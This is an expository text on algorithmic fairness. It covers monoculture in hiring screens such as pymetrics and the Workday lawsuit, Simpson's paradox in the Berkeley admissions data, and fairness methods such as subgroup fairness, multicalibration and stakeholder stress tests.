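The best evidence from hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the vendor's records from December 2018 to December 2022. These cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications did not get a recommendation. Employers very probably reject these applications without reading them, since a position attracts about 2,400 applications.

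For applicants who reported their race, the results look quite different depending on whether one pools the data or takes each position separately.

| | Share recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) |
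| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) |

When results from all positions are pooled, every group passes the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics's own researchers had reported earlier. But the federal guidelines apply the rule to each job, and an average over many jobs can hide disparities in individual ones. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its pooled figures could still be equal. The last column shows the number of positions where a group failed the rule and the difference in rates was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of tests. Without that correction, the count for Black applicants rises from 82 positions to 136. The denominators are smaller than 1,746 because the researchers left out positions where too few applicants had reported their race.

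The 82 positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. These disparities arose even though the games include no questions about race and pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from each model it builds.

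Bommasani and colleagues also followed individuals from one application to the next. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% at all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% at all ten. Only 522 people sent exactly ten applications, so the 4% is about 20 people.

To judge whether these figures are high, the researchers compared them with a baseline of independence. They took a different random applicant for each position, rather than the same one, and calculated how often all of them would be rejected. The real rates were higher than this baseline for every number of applications. As a rough guide to the difference, independent decisions with a rejection rate of 41.8% would reject about 3% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and about one in 6,000 people who applied to ten from all ten.

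Part of the reason is that 42 models served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two positions with the same model got the same score twice. But few people in the data applied to positions at different companies that shared a model. The games themselves are probably a more common cause. Twelve of them are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days. Someone who plays badly one afternoon, because of a headache or a slow computer, takes those results into every application during that time. Varying the models would not fully solve this problem, since they would all still use the same game results.

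### Whether the algorithm caused the agreement

The share of applicants rejected by every employer can exceed the independence baseline even when employers share no algorithm. Suppose half of all applicants would pass any employer's screen with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and every employer decides separately. The average rejection rate is 50%, so under the baseline 6% of people who apply to four employers would fail at all of them. The true figure is (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴)/2, or 21%, because some applicants are stronger than others. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot tell whether the people every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

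They support their baseline with data from another study, in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. These employers did not share a screening procedure, and their rejections closely followed the baseline. Among fictitious applicants with three applications, 41.6% heard back from nobody, compared with a predicted 43.8%. Across all numbers of applications, a statistical test could not distinguish the results from those expected if employers decided independently.

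This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his co-authors wrote the résumés to be about equally appealing, to isolate the effect of traits such as race and age. Employers had few strong or weak applicants to agree about, so their decisions would probably have been nearly independent even if many had used similar tools. The original study also did not generally send the same résumé to several companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés that shared a name and certain other traits as one person's. The comparison shows that the baseline can describe real hiring, but it does not show how much of the excess at pymetrics comes from the algorithms.

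Selection is also a problem. People who find work stop applying, so those who sent ten applications may include many who kept failing. A simulation that pymetrics ran at the researchers' request avoids this problem. It applied 495 of the company's models to a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Even the least successful person passed 52 models, so the models differ enough that nobody in the sample failed them all.

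But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a narrower search. For each person, they drew models at random from those that had screened other applicants to the same jobs. Each person had to face 25 models before the share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. Even a recommendation only puts the application in front of a recruiter, who may reject it. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups studied, so the count of positions with adverse impact is probably too low. Results from a vendor that screens people with games also may not apply to vendors that screen résumés.

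Models from different vendors can also make the same decisions. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave language models from ten companies thousands of simulated hiring decisions, each a choice between two candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate. The base models, which have learned only to continue text, excluded 5.6% of candidates. The finished versions, which were trained further to be useful assistants, excluded 17.3%.

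Most of that increase occurred because the finished models were better at recognizing which candidate suited the job and so agreed more often. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older candidates. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. The profiles were short and invented, and each choice between two candidates had to reject one. Still, ten employers might not avoid monoculture by each buying from a different company.

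### The same number of people go without

If there are more applicants than jobs, some applicants will not get one. Bommasani and colleagues conceded this in 2022, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) bases much of its defence of monoculture on it. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on how monoculture can harm employers.) If 90 firms each hire one of 100 people, ten people will be jobless whether the firms share one algorithm or use 90. Rejection by one firm also does not guarantee rejection by the next, even under monoculture, because once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up ranks first for every remaining firm.

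In their example, candidates A, B and C want two jobs, one at Firm 1, which hires first, and one at Firm 2. Every ranking of the candidates is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possibilities, and C is jobless in the two that put C last, so C's risk is 2/6. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, and C is jobless in the following cases.

| Firm 1 hires | Rankings that lead Firm 1 to do so | Firm 2 then prefers | Rankings that lead Firm 2 to do so | Combinations |
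|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | B to C | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | A to C | 3 | 6 |

C's risk is therefore 12/36, again one in three. Separate algorithms are less likely to all rank C last, but this is offset by the chance that C misses out without being last. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, C, B and Firm 2 ranks them B, C, A, then C is second on both lists and gets no job, whereas second place under monoculture would guarantee C one.

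The same reasoning applies to groups. A single algorithm that ranks every member of a group at the bottom will exclude them all, whereas several algorithms with different biases may each admit some of them. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, while separate ones might do so by accident. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture may be better or worse for disadvantaged groups, depending on the algorithms. They add that discrimination should be easier to find and correct when it comes from a single ranking.

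The argument is correct if the number of jobs stays fixed, but monoculture can leave some jobs unfilled. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models firms that see the same scores and can interview only a few people. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the two best applicants would pass with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. If both firms interview the best applicant, only one can hire, and the expected number of hires is 0.9. If they interview different people, it is 1.7. Firms would do better to avoid each other's favourites, but Baek and colleagues show that a firm can rarely learn from its own records how many rivals are pursuing the same person, so the platform would have to tell it. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a small caveat, but it could matter a lot in markets with many firms and few interviews.

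Hedden and Raghavan's argument also does not apply where any number of people can benefit. A speech recognition system can work for one more user without failing another, so when three systems fail the same person, nobody else benefits. They restrict their conclusion to scarce goods such as jobs, college places and, roughly, loans, and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

### Chances and repeated rejection

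A critic could accept that monoculture leaves the same number of people jobless but object that it gives some of them no chance of a job. Under a fixed shared ranking, each person's chance of a job is either 0 or 1, while separate rankings might give most people a chance somewhere in between. Broome's theory of fairness, which calls for chances in proportion to people's claims, seems to favour separate rankings.

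Hedden and Raghavan answer that job applicants have unequal claims because some are better qualified, and that fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, they say, extreme chances can be closer to the ideal than moderate ones. Suppose two candidates should have chances of 0.9 and 0.1. An algorithm that always picks the stronger candidate gives them 1 and 0, so each chance is off by 0.1. A coin toss gives them 0.5 each, which is off by 0.4. This reply works only if the algorithm ranks people accurately. If it picks the weaker candidate, the chances are 0 and 1, each off by 0.9, and under monoculture every employer makes the same mistake.

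Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year, because they think any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. They also show that the same person can stay jobless when firms use different algorithms. If Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B is neither firm's first choice and is jobless. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is jobless again. This example shows that using different algorithms does not guarantee turnover in who is jobless, but it does not show that monoculture is harmless in practice. Even an applicant to pymetrics who improved quickly would have to wait 330 days to play the games again.

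### What a single algorithm may never learn

Hedden and Raghavan take two objections about information more seriously. The first is that several independent judgments together contain more information than one. In their simulations, firms hired better people when each had its own noisy estimate of every candidate than when all shared a single, equally noisy estimate.

The second concerns exploration, meaning trying out people whose ability is uncertain to learn about them. Suppose the first few recruiters who see a good candidate's profile scroll past it. A platform that always shows whoever looks best will stop showing her profile, and nobody will discover the mistake. With several separate platforms, she would be overlooked only if all of them missed her. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate systems whose users always choose what looks best are more likely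 than a single system to identify the better of two options. In hiring, firms cannot all employ the same favourite and so have to try other people, but separate systems still did better in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations.

Hedden and Raghavan do not think either objection is decisive. Real algorithms make similar mistakes, so using several provides less independent information than the models assume. Many platforms also deliberately show some uncertain candidates. Firms could also combine the separate algorithms into an ensemble that averages their scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 25 scores reduces it to 0.1, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. In the simulations, firms that shared such an ensemble hired better people than firms with separate algorithms. But Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge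 that running every test on every applicant may cost more than it is worth.

These objections concern fairness as well as efficiency. If better-qualified people have stronger claims to a job, as Hedden and Raghavan suppose, a market where employers overlook them more often is less fair to them. So it matters who goes without a job, even if monoculture does not change how many people do.

### Being considered and being hired

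The pymetrics study and the reply to it count different things, which is why they seem to conflict. Bommasani and colleagues count people whom no model recommends to a recruiter, while Hedden and Raghavan count people who end up without a job. Suppose two firms each recommend two of four applicants, A, B, C and D, and then hire one.

| | Shared algorithm | Separate algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 recommends | A and B | A and B |
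| Firm 2 recommends | A and B | C and D |
| People whom nobody recommends | 2 | 0 |
| People without a job | 2 | 2 |

Both papers can therefore be right about what they count, but they disagree about whether it matters that a recruiter considers someone who doesn't get the job. In later work, Creel argues that it does, and that those whom monoculture excludes could reasonably reject it if an alternative that imposes little burden would exclude fewer people. She would prefer that each firm add some randomness to its screening. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some encouragement or interview practice. They compare screening to a sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start.

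For this reason, they study a market in which algorithms make the whole decision, and suggest that if extreme monoculture is fairly benign, milder forms probably are too. That inference is doubtful because it leaves out what recruiters add. In Dane County, the judge made fewer mistakes than the risk score alone would have. If recruiters can likewise spot good applicants whom an algorithm undervalues, then a shared algorithm that hides the same people from all of them changes who gets hired. Settling the matter would require records of whom employers hired, but the pymetrics data stop at the recommendation.

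### What the law tests

American law has several ways to examine a hiring algorithm, each with a different unit of analysis. The four-fifths rule, part of disparate impact law, applies to one job at one employer. Under disparate impact law, a practice can be illegal because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended that.

In 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority (Executive Order 14281). The moves to withdraw the 1978 guidelines followed in 2026. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue, though they can expect less help from the government.

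New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 2023, requires employers that screen applicants with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, and to publish a summary. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all the data before calculating impact ratios. The pymetrics models would have passed an audit that used this method.

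Enforcement has been weak. Lucas Wright and co-authors checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. In an audit of the city's enforcement published in December 2025, the state comptroller found at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies where city officials had found one violation.

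In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a vendor whose software thousands of employers use. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case, Mobley v. Workday, proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, the court let claims under California law go forward because Workday has its headquarters there.

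On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court in two filings to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it says would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers. In the other, it asks the court to break up the age collective, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored the members. Mills reports that a hearing on the age collective is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

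Workday argues, in effect, that there is no monoculture. It says that the plaintiffs challenge three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, applicants to different employers may have faced quite different systems. The pymetrics study suggests that their outcomes could still have coincided, because most of its applicants also faced different models. But the plaintiffs would have to show that outcomes coincided with Workday's software, which matches résumés to job postings and does not use games.

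| Test | Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | One job at one employer | What happens to the same applicants elsewhere |
| New York City's audit | One tool, sometimes with several employers' data combined | Differences between jobs and between employers |
| Mobley v. Workday | One vendor's software across many employers | Rejections unrelated to race, sex, age or disability |
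| Rate of systemic rejection | Each person's applications across a market | Whether the rejected applicants were suitable |

None of the three legal tests applies to the market as a whole. A person whom every employer rejects because of how she plays a game has no discrimination claim unless her rejections are linked to a protected characteristic. Regulators would also struggle to find her. Large employers report the race and sex of their workers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission every year, but only as totals, so nobody can use the reports to follow an applicant from one company to another. Vendors do hold records that allow this, and pymetrics shared its own voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

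## Which population the metric is computed on

Pymetrics's models passed the four-fifths rule when researchers pooled all its clients' positions, but some failed when researchers tested each position separately. Every fairness metric requires someone to decide whose records to count together before calculating a rate. The standard definitions treat the population as fixed, but an analyst can merge it with another, split it or replace it, and any of these changes may alter the result.

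### Berkeley's admissions

The best-known example comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where 12,763 people applied to graduate programmes for the autumn of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell then examined the departments one by one and found no pattern of discrimination against women. The table gives the figures for the six largest departments, using the admission rates in Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*

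| Department | Share of men admitted | Share of women admitted | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments but at a much lower rate overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because about half the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Freedman and colleagues remove the effect by averaging each sex's admission rates across departments, weighting each department by its share of all 4,526 applicants, men and women combined. The adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women.

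*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) uses the case to illustrate conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates among people who share another characteristic, here the department they applied to. Anyone using this metric must decide which characteristics to hold fixed, and the choice depends on whose conduct is in question. If each department chooses its own students, its figures are the relevant ones for judging whether its committee treated men and women alike.

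The pooled figures bear on whether the outcome as a whole was fair. Bickel and his co-authors wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded fields with less funding and worse job prospects. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) concludes that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of what shaped the applicants' choices, even if every committee was impartial. An analyst who reports only the department figures leaves those causes out of the assessment.

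### What the department figures leave open

The statistician William Kruskal questioned even the claim about the committees, because some unrecorded fact, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to one department. All the women live in the state, and the department admits 50 of them. Half the men live in the state, and the department admits 30 of them and 20 of the other 50. It admits 50% of each sex, but among applicants from the state it admits 50% of the women and 60% of the men. The share of applicants who live in the state can differ by sex within a department even if it is the same for men and women across the university.

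Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, tested whether the figures for the six departments could rule out discrimination once one allows for hidden causes like this. Suppose an applicant's sex has no direct effect on admission. Then, if everyone had applied to department C, it would have admitted the same share of men as of women. That share must be at least as large as the share of all men who really did apply there and get in, and the same goes for women. Similar reasoning applies to rejections. For every department, therefore,

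(larger share admitted there) + (larger share rejected there) ≤ 1,

where each term takes whichever sex has the larger share, out of all applicants of that sex. A sum above 1 would prove that sex had a direct effect, given the researchers' other assumptions. A sum below 1 proves nothing, because some set of hidden causes could explain the data with or without discrimination. The Berkeley data satisfy the condition, so Bhadane and colleagues call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable" from these data.

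The test could hardly have given a different result. Among the six departments, department C has the largest sum, about 0.32. If it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have been only 0.44, because just 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied there. The result mainly shows how little anyone can infer from sex, department and decision alone. Data on applicants' qualifications would have been more useful than a more sophisticated test.

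*Evidence for Police Discrimination* concludes from Simpson's paradox that comparing rates gives no evidence for or against discrimination without further assumptions about the situation. This fits Fleisher's view that the strength of a metric as evidence depends on the circumstances.

### Groups within groups

Splitting the population made a gap disappear at Berkeley, but it can also expose one. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a rule that accepts all Black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. The table shows the result for 100 people of each combination of race and gender.

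| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 accepted | 0 accepted | 50% |
| White | 0 accepted | 100 accepted | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex, and it also satisfies equal opportunity for both if half the people of each kind merit acceptance. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen unintentionally. In their experiments, standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments published in 2019 found that common methods for making models fairer often achieved parity on single attributes but left substantial gaps between combinations of them.

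The obvious repair is to check the combinations, but nobody can demand fairness for every possible group. Any imperfect rule treats one group terribly, namely the people about whom it is wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore begin with a specified collection of groups, such as every combination of race, sex and disability. A rule satisfies their version of demographic parity, called subgroup fairness, if for every group g in the collection

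(g's share of the population) × |overall acceptance rate − g's acceptance rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small number that the designer chooses. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. A version for false positive rates works in the same way.

They train a rule that meets the condition through a game between two algorithms. The Learner proposes a rule that is as accurate as possible. The Auditor searches the collection for the group with the worst violation, and the Learner must account for that group in its next proposal. After many rounds, the Learner arrives at a random mixture of rules that is close to the most accurate one satisfying the condition.

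The Auditor's search is the hard part, since 18 yes-or-no attributes give 262,144 full combinations. The search amounts to predicting a rule's decisions from people's protected attributes. If a rule accepts half of all applicants and its decisions can be predicted from those attributes more accurately than by a coin toss, it must treat some group differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method always solves this problem, even for simple kinds of groups. But ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. On a dataset about communities and crime, their algorithm roughly equalized false positive rates across a very large class of groups defined by 18 protected attributes, and the resulting models' predictions were still useful.

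The guarantee protects small groups less, because the formula multiplies each gap by the group's size. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the overall acceptance rate is 50%. A rule can then reject every member of a group that makes up 2% of the population, or 20,000 people among a million applicants, and still satisfy the guarantee, since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable. In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) point out that each additional attribute multiplies the number of subgroups and shrinks the sample in each. If 10,000 applicants divide evenly among the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes, each combination has about ten people. A group of ten with a true acceptance rate of 50% will often show a rate of 30% or 70% by chance. The data therefore provide the least evidence about the people a single-attribute audit is most likely to miss.

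### Accurate scores for every describable group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same weakness in group metrics but requires accurate predictions in every subgroup instead of equal rates. Suppose 40 people in a poor district would each repay a loan with probability 0.9, and the other 60 with probability 0.2. A bank that gives all 100 a score of 0.48 is calibrated for the district, because on average 48 of them would repay. But if its cut-off is 0.5, it rejects everyone, including the 40 who are very likely to repay.

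A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, within some tolerance, for every group in a large collection. The groups may overlap and need not be defined by race or sex. A designer could include every group defined by a combination of four recorded facts.

The algorithm repeatedly looks for a group in the collection whose members with a given score repay at a different rate from that score, and corrects their scores. Suppose the 40 good borrowers are the people in the district who have never missed a rent payment, and the collection includes this group. The algorithm finds that members with a score of 0.48 repay 90% of the time, so it raises their scores to 0.9. It then finds that the people in the district who still have a score of 0.48 repay only 20% of the time, so it lowers their scores to 0.2. Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, so the process must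 eventually stop.

This is also why multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any model can be made multicalibrated with at most a slight increase in average squared error. A lender mainly concerned with profit therefore has little reason to resist multicalibration, whereas equalizing acceptance or error rates may require the lender to make worse predictions.

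The amount of data required depends much more on the size of the groups than on their number. Under the bound, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the required sample, while halving the size of the smallest group almost triples it. Halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample by about 45. As with subgroup fairness, the guarantee covers only groups above some minimum size.

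The method also cannot distinguish people whose recorded data are identical. If the bank records only the district, it cannot pick out the 40 good borrowers, and 0.48 is the best score it can give anyone there. Someone still has to choose the collection of groups. With a rule such as "any four recorded facts", the designer does not have to guess in advance which groups a model will neglect, but someone has to choose which facts to record.

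### One threshold, two false positive rates

Multicalibration can leave error rates very unequal between groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with an example about weather forecasts. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were excellent. The mayor of A might complain that her city's dry days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's dry days, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

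The same thing happens when a court applies one cut-off to everybody. Suppose it detains people whose risk of a new arrest is above 50%, and its risk estimates are perfectly accurate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk, all released | 100 | 150 |
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 100 | 50 |
| Detained people who would not be arrested again | 40 | 20 |
| All people who would not be arrested again | 120 | 140 |
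| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |

The court treats people at the same risk identically, but among people who would not be arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be in jail as those in group B. To equalize these jailing rates, the court would have to release 57 people at 60% risk in group A or detain 33 people at 20% risk in group B.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court applies the same standard to each group depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off. A false positive rate also counts people far from the cut-off, so it changes with the spread of risk in each group. False positive rates can therefore differ even when base rates are equal. A third group of 200 people, all at 40% risk, would have the same 40% base rate as group A, but the court would detain none of them, so the group's false positive rate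 would be zero.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018) show the effect in real data on diabetes. They estimated diabetes risk for about 15,000 American adults from age, body mass index and race, and applied a proposed guideline to screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. The guideline would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, or 79% and 67% of those who do not have diabetes. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans would screen 75% of each group. But some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white Americans at low risk would be tested needlessly.

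They also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. They conclude that a violation usually reflects how risk is distributed more than the quality of the decisions, and that designers should weigh a policy's consequences directly.

The argument is strongest in medicine, where the patient bears the test's harms and also receives its benefits. Detention harms the defendant for the benefit of others, so a single threshold less obviously serves everyone's interests. Someone who thinks courts should spread the burden of mistaken detention more evenly may accept some loss of public safety in exchange.

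The argument also assumes accurate risk estimates, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves show how the estimates can be wrong. A model that leaves out race underestimates diabetes risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. A nominal threshold of 1.5% then corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Similarly, among people with a COMPAS score of seven in Broward County, about 55% of women reoffended, compared with 65% of men. A court that used one cut-off for both would have held women to a stricter standard.

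An analyst can detect those errors by comparing scores with outcomes in each group. Errors in the outcomes themselves are worse, because this comparison doesn't reveal them. Suppose two people, one from each group, both have a 65% chance of committing an offence. Police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so an offence there leads to an arrest 90% of the time, compared with 60% in group B's. Their chances of a new arrest are then 59% and 39%, and only the person from group A would be detained under a 50% cut-off. The score gives the correct chance of arrest in both groups, so even multicalibration would not change it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address unfair data.

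Because of infra-marginality, unequal error rates do not prove a double standard. But a court with a single cut-off has a single standard only if a given score means the same thing for everyone in the respect that matters.

### Moving a rule to another place

Error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, so they can change when a rule is applied to a different population. Suppose that in one county, two groups each have 100 people at 20% risk and 100 at 60%. The 50% cut-off gives each group a false positive rate of 33%, and the vendor truthfully advertises equal error rates. A second county then buys the score. Group A has the same mix of risk there, but group B has 150 people at 20% risk and 50 at 60%. The false positive rate is now 33% for group A and 14% for group B, even though the score is as accurate as before and the judges follow it exactly. This is a precise example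 of what Selbst and colleagues called the portability trap.

A score that is calibrated in one population may not be calibrated in another. Suppose a score of 0.4 goes to rural people whose risk is 0.3 and urban people whose risk is 0.5. The score is calibrated in a county where half the people who receive it are rural. In a county where 90% of them are rural, only 32% of people with the score have the outcome. A score calibrated separately for rural and urban people would not have this problem, so multicalibration offers some protection when a new place mixes familiar groups in new proportions. It doesn't help if people with the same characteristics have a different risk in the new place than in the original one.

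*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example of that second problem. A model trained in Broward County might learn that certain kinds of postcode are associated with reoffending, while in Canyon County, Idaho, the relationship is reversed. The researchers, who worked at Meta, think that the parties to the COMPAS dispute argued too much about metrics and too little about which defendants to calculate them on. They want people to ask of every fairness claim, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

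They collect a dozen or so complaints about real systems and describe each as a failure on some set of examples unlike the training data. Object recognition did worse on photographs from lower-income households, and commercial software that guesses a person's gender misclassified Black women about forty times as often as white men. These cases are good evidence that an average can conceal a failure, but weaker evidence about transfer, because a model can fail a group even in the place where its developers trained it. Measuring transfer would require taking a rule that passed a fairness metric at one site and calculating the same metric at another.

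They propose replacing the single test population with many. Each stakeholder puts together a "stress test", a set of examples that reflects its concerns. For a risk score, defence lawyers might collect cases of people who were released and did not reoffend, a victims' group might collect cases of violent reoffending, and a county might use its own defendants from last year. The system passes a test if it meets a threshold set in advance, such as 80% accuracy. It counts as fair only with respect to a particular collection of tests, and only if it passes them all. Some stakeholders keep their examples secret so that the developer cannot tune the model to them. A failure may lead the developer to improve the model, restrict where people use it, or ask whether the task suits machine learning.

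A county that insisted on testing the score on its own defendants would have discovered the unequal error rates before buying it. The tests also don't require anyone to record race or sex. But they can conflict. For example, a score that recommends releasing everyone passes the defence lawyers' test and fails the victims' group's. Stakeholders would then argue over pass marks, which is the conflict between error rates in another form. Collecting good examples also takes money and access to records, and defendants have less of both than vendors do. Lopez-Paz and colleagues accept that stakeholders will submit incompatible tests, and see this as a way to bring the disagreement into the open.

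### Who draws the groups

All these repairs assume that groups exist and that someone can say who belongs to which. Even age, which is easy to measure, is hard to divide into groups. Regoli and colleagues, who work at or with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, note that applicants under 30 may do as well as those over 60 while applicants aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. American credit law forbids age discrimination, but that does not settle where a lender testing its model should divide the ages.

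Race is harder to classify, partly because many people belong to more than one racial group. Suppose an employer selects 40 of 100 Black applicants, 60 of 100 white applicants, and 35 of 50 applicants who have one Black and one white parent. If the analyst counts the last group as Black, the selection rates are 50% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, and the impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the analyst counts them as white, the same decisions give rates of 40% and 63% and a ratio of 0.63, which fails.

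Laws also differ in which groups they protect. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on many grounds, including property, birth and political opinion, but the EU directives that Regoli and colleagues list are narrower. They cover religion, age, disability and sexual orientation at work, but only race, ethnic origin and gender in access to goods and services. An auditor who relied on these directives would check a hiring model for religious disparities but could overlook the same disparities in a shop's prices.

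The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* gives a reason to single out some groups. If one employer rejects left-handed people, its policy is arbitrary, but left-handed people can work elsewhere. Race and gender have shaped access to jobs, schools, credit and housing together, often over generations. If handedness did the same, it would deserve the same attention. On this view, the choice of groups rests on a claim about how a society works, which an algorithm that searches for large gaps cannot establish. An Auditor that reports the worst gap among thousands of combinations may pick a group with no such history and miss a smaller gap that adds to a long history of unequal access.

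Some critics argue that race is not something a metric can isolate. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes an argument by the philosopher Lily Hu about a well-known experiment. For a 2004 paper, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers the same fictitious résumés under names that suggested different races. Researchers often describe such experiments as changing race and holding everything else constant. Hu argues that this is incoherent, because race is bound up with the schools, neighbourhoods and careers that the description treats as separate.

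Her objection applies to the Berkeley case. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the direct effect of sex on admission by imagining female applicants who keep their choice of department but change the sex on their application forms. If being a woman in 1973 partly consisted of being steered away from some departments, changing only the form leaves much of the applicant's sex unchanged.

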